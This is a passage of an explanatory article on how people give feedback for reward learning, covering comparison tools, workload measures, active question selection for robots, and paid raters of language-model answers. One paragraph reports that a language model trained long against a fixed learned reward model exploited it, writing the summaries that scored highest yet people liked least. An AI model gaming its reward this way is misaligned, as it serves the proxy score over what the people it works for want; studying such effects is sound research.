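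The lower error rate is also hard to interpret. Kompatscher and colleagues think that people make fewer mistakes when they see several examples of each kind of behaviour. That is plausible, but the two tools also involved different comparisons. The pairwise software selected pairs on which reward models disagreed, which tend to be close, while users of the groupwise tool could choose groups that were easy to tell apart. Because there were more labels in total, the number of wrong labels rose from about 26 to 41 per person.

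### Why the better robots could be luck

The average reward was 61% higher with the groupwise tool, but the researchers do not claim statistical significance because they had only ten participants. Each person trained one agent per tool, so the random seed could have affected every comparison. The groupwise agent did better in seven of the ten cases. If the tools were equally good, it would still have about a 17% chance of doing better in at least seven.

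A single success also raised the groupwise average. The best agent scored over 2,500, while the other nine averaged no more than about 880.

The simulations provide stronger evidence that the approach can work. Across six tasks, with five runs of each, agents trained by a simulated teacher that explored the clips and chose its own groups earned a 69% higher average reward than agents trained by one that compared pairs (p = 0.009). However, this teacher chose groups by looking up their true returns. A person has to find useful groups by watching clips, which takes time and attention.

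Participants rated the groupwise tool as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent said the tool let him choose better videos but was "more cognitively demanding". Some participants gave more labels with the groupwise tool but trained worse agents. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the tool for attentive, well-trained users, and their study does not show whether newcomers would benefit.

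*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study whose result also favoured groups, used people's choices to set the priorities of a simulated household robot, such as speed and safety. People then judged whether the robot's behaviour suited a given situation, such as searching quietly at midnight, better than behaviour meant for a different situation. Guessing would give a success rate of 50%.

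| Feedback | Answers | Recordings watched | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 100 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 58.8% |

Comparing groups required fewer answers but as much watching. People usually spend longer watching robots than clicking, so this may not have saved much time. A single written instruction, which ChatGPT converted into priorities, achieved 60.0%, which was better than 50 pairwise answers did.

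### What NASA-TLX measures

Kompatscher and colleagues asked for simple ratings of each tool. The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) questionnaire, which Sandra Hart and colleagues developed for aviation in the 1980s, is more detailed. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A low score for performance means the person felt successful, so lower is better on every scale.

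The original version contains some pairwise comparisons of its own. Each person goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and says which of the two matters more to their idea of workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight $w_i$, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings $r_i$:

$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Suppose someone rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 and everything else at 20. If they chose mental demand in all five of its pairs, their weighted score is (5 × 80 + 10 × 20) / 15 = 40. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here gives 30. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

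NASA-TLX ratings measure how a task felt, which may not match how long it took or how well the person did. Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce very high workload ratings because it is boring. Judging hundreds of similar clips could have the same effect, and one of Kompatscher's experts called the pairwise tool "slightly boring and repetitive". A rating can also depend on what the person did just before. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high, so NASA-TLX is better for comparing tasks than for deciding whether one is acceptable.

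### Three ways to instruct an assistive robot

Comparing clips may be much more tiring for people with severe physical impairments, who are also among those with the most to gain from a household robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) recruited ten adults with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms. Their conditions included spinal cord injury, stroke and ALS, a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. Their average age was 45, and they scored 48 out of 91 on the physical part of a standard measure of independence but almost full marks on the cognitive part.

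Participants watched recordings of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. They had to convey how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep. Everyone tried three methods, in varying order:

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
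| Pairwise comparison | chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour | stopped at 30 min |
| Natural language | watched the task in stages and commented freely | 6 min 16 s |

Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them. At that rate, all 153 would have taken almost two hours.

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model interpreted them using a framework from occupational therapy, then turned them into rules. One such rule was to keep a medium distance by default but a larger one when approaching the person's side. The system repeated this process ten times, and a second language model picked the version with the fewest logical faults. No agent learned by trial and error, so the study tests ways of asking about preferences, not the full training loop.

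Participants gave natural language lower average workload ratings than pairwise comparison on all six NASA-TLX scales. They spent about five times as long on the comparisons, so the difference in ratings combines the effect of the method with the effect of working for half an hour.

The results for natural language and the questionnaire were closer. Natural language took two minutes longer, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding and felt more successful. On average, they rated it slightly higher for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was still exhausted from the pairwise comparisons, and report that the difference reverses when that person is excluded.

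Hart's warning about earlier tasks makes this explanation plausible. But several other participants probably also went straight from the comparisons to natural language, and removing only the one with the worst ratings favours the researchers' method. The paper gives no significance tests for the workload ratings, and with ten people the small differences from the questionnaire could easily be due to chance.

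The study also doesn't show which method produced the best robot. Participants mostly approved of the rules derived from their comments, and three occupational therapists judged them safe. But the researchers did not test the behaviour that the questionnaire answers would have produced, and the pairwise data were incomplete. Natural language is a promising way to reduce effort, but the study doesn't show how it affects accuracy.

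### Was exhaustive pairing a fair baseline?

Few systems ask about every pair. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so nine versions of a robot's behaviour make 36 pairs and eighteen make 153. Someone with consistent preferences can find their favourite of nine in eight comparisons by keeping the winner each time and comparing it with the next option.

Shankar and colleagues chose the exhaustive method because it does not assume that preferences are consistent. In their example, a person prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. These preferences still fit a consistent ranking, such as fast and talkative first, slow and silent second, slow and talkative third, and fast and silent last. A method that scores whole combinations could learn this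 ranking without asking about every pair.

The researchers also considered methods that choose the most informative questions, but dismissed them as still too demanding without testing them. A study of game controller vibrations suggests that such methods can be easy to use, at least for different people and a different task. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, asked 13 participants aged 18 to 43 to compare 40 pairs of three-second vibrations. After each answer, the software chose the next pair expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Participants also rated their confidence in each choice, and the software gave less weight to answers with lower confidence.

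The 40 comparisons took 763 seconds on average, or just under 13 minutes. On NASA-TLX scales from 0 to 20, participants gave these average ratings:

| Scale | Rating |
|---|---|
| Effort | 7.7 |
| Mental demand | 5.2 |
| Time pressure | 3.0 |
| Physical demand | 2.5 |
| Performance | 2.2 |
| Frustration | 1.6 |
| Plain average | 3.7 |

In a short test with four pairs per person, the software then correctly predicted 48 of participants' 52 choices (92.3%). Most of these pairs were fairly easy, since they set the predicted favourite against a signal that the software ranked in the middle or at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group that answered randomly chosen questions, so the study does not show how much selecting the questions helped.

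Even well-chosen comparisons might have taken too long in the paralysis study. Participants took about 44 seconds per comparison, so 40 comparisons would still have taken 29 minutes. They could have made only eight in the time they spent on natural language. Shankar and colleagues may therefore be right that comparisons are too slow for this group, but their experiment shows this only for exhaustive comparisons. A fairer test would give participants a few well-chosen comparisons of shorter recordings and check how well the robot suited them under each method.

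### Seconds per comparison

The time for one comparison varies more than tenfold between studies, even before allowing for differences in what the researchers counted.

| Study | Material | Seconds per comparison | Time counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | robot and game clips | 3 to 5 | answering |
| Kompatscher et al., pairs | robot clips | 6.2 | feedback rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | vibrations | 19 | whole comparison phase |
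| Shankar and colleagues | robot recordings | 44 | 30 minutes of comparisons |
| Muslimani and Taylor | pole-balancing clips | 40 to 60 | entire visit |

Muslimani and Taylor's figure is high mainly because it includes time spent on instructions and waiting for agents to train. The other differences are probably largely due to how long the material takes to play. People can watch two clips side by side, but they have to feel two vibrations one after the other, which takes at least six seconds. Zhang's participants spent the other 13 seconds replaying the vibrations, deciding and rating their confidence.

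Playing time may also explain why people in the paralysis study worked at such similar speeds. Their impairments differed widely, but their totals varied by only about two comparisons around the average of 41. The totals would probably have varied more if people had spent most of the time operating the controls or deciding. Kompatscher's experts, who had no such impairments, each gave between 138 and 248 pairwise answers.

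These differences matter when a method needs many answers. The Apple study used 1,000 labels per agent. Answering that many questions would take 1.7 hours at the speed of Kompatscher's experts, 5.3 hours at the speed recorded in the vibration study and 12 hours at the speed recorded in the paralysis study.

A slow answer can be worth the time if it gives the reward model more information. If the model already gives the person's choice a 95% probability, an answer provides about 0.3 bits of information on average. If the model gives both options equal probability, a reliable answer provides one bit. Three such answers therefore provide about as much information as ten predictable ones, and would save time even if each took three times as long. But they may feel harder, and the gain disappears if the person is guessing.

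## Choosing robot questions that people can answer easily

In active query selection, software estimates how informative and how difficult a question is before anyone sees the clips. In the robot studies that use it, researchers describe each movement by a few measurements, called features, such as how close the arm comes to a laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the software only has to learn the weights.

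The software keeps many guesses about the weights and looks for the comparison whose answer should best distinguish between them. After each answer, it raises the probability of the guesses under which that answer was likely.

### Informative for whom?

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) objected that volume removal, a leading method of the time, ignored whether people could answer its questions. Volume removal picks the question expected to rule out the most guesses about what a person wants. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second could be right. The best question by this standard compares 4.9 with 5.1, because the answer halves the range. A perfect teacher could answer it, but most people couldn't tell the two movements apart.

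Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a question comparing two identical clips gets the best possible volume-removal score. The method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a different good question.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(a \mid Q, w)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $w$ is a guess about the weights. $H$ is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is given all the guesses. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the person's weights were known, averaged over the guesses. When a person can't decide between the clips, the second term is large, which reduces the gain.

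Suppose there are two equally likely guesses: the person gives a movement one point for every metre per second of speed, or takes one point off. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these results:

| Speeds compared | Chance of choosing the preferred speed | First term | Second term | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 55% | 1.00 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 3 and 7 m/s | 98% | 1.00 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.87 bits |

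A perfect teacher's answer to either question would provide a full bit of information, but a real person's answer to the first provides almost none. If the person picks 5.1, the software's confidence that they like speed rises only from 50% to 55%, whereas picking 7 would raise it to 98%. Volume removal scores questions only by how unpredictable the answer is to the software, so it scores these two equally.

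### Testing the questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulations, one of a car in traffic and one of a machine that tosses an object into baskets. Another 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past an obstacle. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one.

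On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions easier than the volume-removal questions in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that participants could not tell apart, a significant difference in both simulations. At the end of each simulation, participants watched one movement generated from each method's learned weights and preferred the information-gain movement (p < 0.05). They judged the movements by their own preferences instead of a reference reward, which few studies in this field allow participants to do.

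The evidence on ease could be a little weaker than the p-value suggests if the researchers treated every rating as independent. But their test on indistinguishable pairs did account for each person seeing both methods, and its result was in the same direction.

The formula can also be wrong about what people find easy, because it depends only on the gap in reward. If a slight tilt of a mug greatly changes the reward, the formula predicts an easy choice between a tilted mug and an upright one, even if the tilt is barely visible on screen. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

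They also proposed an "About Equal" button, with a model of when people would press it. At the setting they used in simulations, the model predicts that a person presses it 46% of the time when two clips have equal rewards and 4% when the rewards differ by four points. With simulated teachers, the button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. The human study did not include the button, so it does not show whether real people would use it as the model predicts.

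Later questions can become less pleasant to answer. As its estimate of the person's preferences improves, the software tends to pick closely matched pairs, much as selection by disagreement did in Mu and colleagues' analysis. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *Improving through Interaction* that these clips tend to show mediocre behaviour, so the person sees no progress even though the estimate is improving. Their method asks people to rank several clips, chosen from around the best behaviour found so far and spaced out so that people can tell them apart.

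### When a question is worth asking

Because even easy questions take time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no remaining question would gain more than its penalty. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per question, for example, the software would ask about 3 and 7 metres per second but not about 4.9 and 5.1. They tested this rule only on simulated teachers, with penalties they had tuned themselves. Using it with people would require deciding how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

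*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) measures a question's value by how much the answer is expected to improve what the robot does next. A question about changing lanes has no value when the car would stay in its lane whatever the person said. Asking whether to overtake or slow down could be worth an interruption if the car is stuck behind a slower one.

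They tested this in an online driving simulation with 22 people, who first stated their preferred speed and lane. The new method asked an average of about 8 questions, compared with about 10 for a method that asked whenever it was uncertain and about 9 for one that asked at random times. Participants rated the new method 5.3 out of 7 for asking at important moments, and the others 4.0 and 4.2. Among people who cared more about speed than lane, the car's average speed differed from their preference by 8% with the new method, 15% with the uncertainty method and 11% with random timing.

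The uncertainty method did poorly partly because it asked the same question at consecutive steps, 8.5 times on average, which the new method never did. A simple rule against repeating a question might therefore have narrowed the gap.

### Changing the scene to get a clearer question

Even the best available question may be poor if every possible movement looks much the same, so *CRED* changes the scene as well as the clips. It picks several very different guesses about the weights, works out the best movement for each, and compares the two movements that provide the most information. It also searches for a scene that makes the movements differ more, for example by moving objects on a table or replacing grass with gravel on a delivery route.

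The 25 participants used this method and two others in random order, making six comparisons per task with each. They saw paths drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. In the tabletop task, the researchers told them to prefer paths where the robot did not carry a cup of coffee above electronics. In the delivery task, the researchers told them to avoid asphalt roads and said that crossing grass might use more energy.

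Of the two other methods, one paired random movements in randomly changed scenes, and the second paired movements based on the current best guess, with some random variation, in a fixed scene. The table gives median results. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the researchers' reward over a range of feature values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | CRED | Random movements | Best-guess movements |
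|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly more accurate than the other methods in every comparison except the one against random movements on the tabletop task. The researchers saw a few outliers there and suspected that those participants had not followed the instructions.

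CRED also had better workload scores, but these combine all six NASA-TLX scales, so they do not show how much of the difference was in mental demand. The paper also does not give the range of the scores, so the half-point difference is hard to interpret.

CRED changed both the scene and the way of choosing movements, so the comparison with best-guess movements does not show which part helped people. In simulations, removing either part made learning slower or less accurate. The best-guess method was only loosely based on the work of Christiano and colleagues. It learned the same few weights as CRED instead of training a neural network, so its poor result is weak evidence about their original method.

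The lower accuracy on the delivery task may partly reflect reasonable disagreement with the researchers' formula, which penalised asphalt two and a half times as heavily as grass, and grass twice as heavily as extra distance. The instructions described in the paper do not mention these ratios, so someone who accepted a longer detour to avoid grass could have followed the instructions and still lowered the accuracy score. Six comparisons were also few for this task, since CRED needed around 16 to learn it well from simulated teachers.

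### Telling people what to look at

A question can also be hard because the clips differ in several ways at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested whether it helps to tell people which feature the robot is uncertain about. In their simulation, a robot arm had to carry a mug of coffee across a table while keeping the mug upright, staying low, and staying away from a laptop and a person.

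The software began with ten simulated demonstrations that ignored one of these goals, either the laptop or the person. A standard method would treat the demonstrations as evidence about every goal, including the neglected one. The new method, called an informed prior, keeps what the demonstrations showed about the other goals but starts afresh on the neglected one. The formula for information gain then gives higher scores to questions about that goal.

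In a two-by-two within-subjects design, each of the 12 participants used the standard method and the informed prior, both with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. Each participant made 80 comparisons, ten for each of two tasks in all four conditions.

Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward by taking the 20 movements it ranked highest from a test set and rating them on the true reward. The informed prior and the explanation each improved this score by about the same amount (p < 0.001 for both), and using them together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002).

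Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They reduced reported workload, on which the informed prior had no effect:

| Condition | Workload (0 to 100) | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard method with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

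The preference ranks did not differ significantly (p = 0.23), and the comments were divided. One participant found a cue about which feature to attend to helpful, and another said teaching was easier when they knew what was unclear to the robot. But a third was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and a fourth liked balancing the features without guidance.

The third participant had noticed a real weakness. When the software gives an explanation, it assumes that people judge only by the feature it names. It can then learn from their answers that distance from the laptop matters, but not how much extra distance would justify tilting the mug slightly. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score declined as more answers came in. Explanations may therefore perform close to their best in a test of ten questions. Merker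 and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the software learns, but they have not tested how people would react to instructions that change midway.

Some of the benefit of explanations may come from people paying attention to the right feature, and some from the software ignoring the other features when it interprets their answers. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), suggests that the software's contribution can be large. In that study, another 12 people corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand. Explanations led to better learned rewards than no guidance, but the differences were no longer significant when the researchers interpreted all the demonstrations as if people had focused on the neglected feature. Applying the same check to the comparisons would show how much the explanations changed people's answers.

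The explanations in the comparison study also named the right feature every time. A deployed robot would have to infer which feature the teacher had neglected from the teacher's demonstrations. In simulations, when the software wrongly identified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and started from a worse position.

### Comparing clips or guiding the arm

People could teach the missing goal by giving more demonstrations instead of answering questions. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of the earlier group, which had received similar explanations but gave demonstrations by guiding a real robot arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, not a significant difference (p = 0.21). Excluding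 physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7.

The large gap in physical demand is good evidence that, as expected, clicking on videos takes less physical effort than moving a robot arm. The smaller differences are much harder to interpret. The two groups contained different people, who worked in different settings and gave different amounts of feedback. With 12 people in each group, the analysis could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The results therefore cannot show that comparing videos is as mentally demanding as moving the arm, or that it teaches a robot better for the same effort.

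Comparisons may not save time either. The earlier participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. Each demonstration took about 17 seconds, so all six took about 100 seconds. Twenty comparisons would take about two minutes at the 6.2 seconds per comparison recorded for Kompatscher's experts.

In an older experiment, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 2020) asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person tried both methods. In one, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they made the two methods about equally effective at teaching a simulated robot.

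Participants thought the robot taught with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that method for future use (p < 0.05 for both). Although many had struggled to steer the arm, participants did not rate the comparison method as significantly easier (p = 0.30). Several complained about the roughly 45-second wait while the software prepared each question, which adds up to 11 minutes over 15 questions. The software chose its questions by volume removal, and one participant found them hard to understand. Faster software and clearer questions might have made comparisons feel easier, but this experiment could not test that.

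### Why ten answers can be enough

Ten answers of at most one bit each can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. That is enough for a robot with four features if each weight has only five possible levels, which gives 625 combinations. In the coffee task, the demonstrations had already covered three of the four goals, so even less remained to be learned from the ten questions.

The reward models in the Atari and walking studies were neural networks with far more parameters. They started from screen images or joint positions and had to learn which details mattered and by how much, so they needed hundreds or thousands of answers. The feature-based studies needed few answers, but that does not show that a neural network could learn from ten well-chosen questions.

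Researchers determined much of what the software could learn when they chose the features. Bıyık and colleagues described driving with four features: position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. Someone who mainly disliked sudden braking could answer any number of questions without teaching the software to avoid it, because it had no weight for braking.

A feature can also measure the right quantity inaccurately. When Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, they measured its distance from the stove using the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well for keeping away from it.

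## Paid raters of language-model answers

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, have hired people to compare answers because nobody can describe a good written answer with four measured features. The training loop is much the same as for a robot, with the language model as the policy.

A clip shows many actions in a row, but language-model training usually treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. This removes the difference between judging by partial return and judging by regret, because the answer with the higher reward always has the lower regret. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same best possible result, and in training nothing happens after the answer ends. In a real conversation, a rater might also care about what the user would have to ask next.

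Text also has no reference reward, so researchers can only check a rater's judgments against other raters' or against the same rater's other judgments, and they need people again to judge the finished model.

### Hiring raters who agree with the researchers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to use paid raters that went badly. Labellers from Scale AI received instructions and about 100 example comparisons. They agreed with the researchers on 46% of questions about summaries and 38% of questions about sentiment, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

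In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this by supervising raters closely. They collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They don't give the total number of raters but thank 36 contractors by name. If nobody else took part, the contractors averaged about 1,800 comparisons each.

New raters began with paid training, during which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. After reading it, they gave their preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could track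 agreement. The researchers also discussed hard cases with raters in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to a much wider range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Candidates were expected to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on which text was sensitive and on how to rank answers, though this cut-off was flexible. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

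These raters ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and one of nine contains 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. As with Kompatscher's groups of clips, each ranking produced several labels at once. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

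| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | raters with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | raters with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |

The first two figures come from a subset of the summary comparisons. Guessing would give 50% if ties are left out. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters hired without a screening test agreed with one another more than the screened raters did. The two groups may have judged different material, so this doesn't show that screening made raters less consistent, but it gives no sign that screening helped.

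High agreement also means less when researchers choose raters for agreeing with them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's raters and researchers. To test how much the result depended on individual raters, they divided the raters into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. They therefore worked almost as well for new raters hired by the same company, though this may not hold for the public.

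The summary study also tested what happens when a model trains for too long on a fixed reward model learned from people, which the Atari studies had left open. Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of the model, letting some drift further than others from its original way of writing. Raters found that a little optimisation improved the summaries but a lot made them worse, and eventually people least liked the summaries that the reward model scored highest. Models can therefore exploit a fixed reward model even when it is learned from human answers.

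### How much to tell the raters

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers explain that they really cared about the evaluation priorities, but that training on them would have required difficult decisions about when the model should refuse a request.

In 2022, Anthropic, another AI developer, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). It selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than for their agreement on the labels. Researchers agreed with these workers 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the summary study. Looser instructions may explain part of the gap, but open-ended conversations are also harder to judge than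 summaries of a few dozen words.

Neither project randomly assigned raters to different instructions, so neither can show how much the wording affected their answers. The controlled evidence of this effect comes from the driving-game studies.

### Slips or different tastes?

When two raters disagree, one may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 79% expected if everyone judged by the same standard and made independent mistakes. But stable personal tastes could produce the same pattern, since a majority vote also averages those out.

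Asking the same person twice separates the two explanations better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each choice had an 80% chance of matching a lasting preference, two choices would match 68% of the time, so one choice in five may have been a mistake. This estimate is rough because the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

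The researchers tested their models only on strong preferences, because people often reversed their slight ones. Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but still better to keep than to discard. An inconsistent label can carry some information about which answer is better, even if it is a poor test of whether a model is right.

Raters' inconsistencies do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters of the same kind would not have corrected those verdicts.

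Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold their choices. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained ten of their choices. Before four of those explanations, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and falsely told them they had chosen it. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases, and 39 people never objected. Some wrote detailed praise for the answer they had rejected.

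Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said so. Someone who noticed but assumed a software fault, or did not want to complain, counted as fooled. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them afterwards though they had never objected.

Wu concludes that the circumstances in which people are asked affect the preferences that reach the reward model. The swaps are weak evidence for this, because they came after participants had chosen, and an ordinary labelling site would have saved the original choice. The experiment shows that people can lose track of which answer they picked, but it doesn't show that they picked badly. It is more worrying that participants' original choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above guessing.

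Wu also trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the labels. The models learned almost nothing when the labels on the closest 30% of pairs were reversed, but reversing those on the clearest 30% did much less damage. In the pole-balancing experiment, by contrast, errors on near-identical pictures were fairly harmless. Wu's test probably exaggerates the harm from honest uncertainty, because it reversed every label on the close pairs, while a rater who guessed would get about half of them right.

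### Reading time

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters each compared 60 pairs of stories, scoring each pair on six qualities. Each story was about 450 words long. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, or more than five hours per person. The researchers plotted each person's pace to look for fatigue and found no sign of rushing as the work went on.

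Raters can keep a steady pace without paying steady attention, and some were fast from the start. One had a median time of 108 seconds. Reading both stories in that time requires 500 words a minute, about twice an ordinary reading speed, and leaves no time to give the six scores. Removing that person changed the overall result no more than removing some of the slower raters did, so speed alone did not identify a bad rater.

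Raters who have already read two long answers can give more feedback in little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds, 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which gave about ten training pairs instead of one. Because the language model helped produce nine of those pairs, the set contains less human judgement than ten separate comparisons would.

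For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They instructed a language model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer to each of 30 legal tasks. Each lawyer alternated between comparing a task's three answers in pairs and scoring each answer on a rubric, a detailed list of criteria written by other legal experts. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

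Lawyers identified the better answer 66.9% of the time when comparing answers and 54.2% of the time when scoring them with a rubric. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. Comparisons were quicker partly because three answers make three pairs, so a lawyer had already read both answers in the last pair. But the lawyers read three answers per task under either method, so comparing was still faster overall.

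The lawyers may also have saved time by favouring longer answers, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues made new versions of the weaker answers that reversed the length difference, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about two-thirds of the original above-chance preference for the better answer. Favouring longer answers is not necessarily a bias, because a legal analysis that covers more exceptions is both longer and better.

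A reward model can give length more weight than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

| Material | Time per comparison | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and game clips, Christiano and colleagues | 3 to 5 seconds | about 1 hour |
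| Legal answers, Yang and colleagues | 1.9 minutes | 32 hours |
| Pairs of stories, with six scores | 5.2 minutes | 87 hours |
| Long chatbot answers | 7.0 minutes | 116 hours |

### Answering as a trainer instead of a user

People may answer differently when they know a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants who believed they were training an AI more often gave up money to reject unfair splits. They kept doing so after the researchers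 told them the training was over.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, followed this up with three more experiments. Some participants learned that the AI would later respond to their own proposals. They could have profited by teaching it to accept unfair offers, but still rejected them. The researchers attribute this to intuition about fairness.

A rater who knows that a chatbot will learn from the ratings might similarly favor what they think a chatbot ought to say over what would be most useful. The instructions from Ouyang and colleagues encourage the opposite by telling raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant. The ultimatum game experiments give little idea of how large the effect would be for written answers, because the game has clear stakes and a familiar norm of fairness.

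### What a comparison costs

Christiano and colleagues estimated that a comparison of two Atari clips cost less than a cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with prices updated for 2026, puts the price of a human comparison of chatbot answers at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $1 per comparison, a dataset the size of the Reddit one would cost about $65,000.

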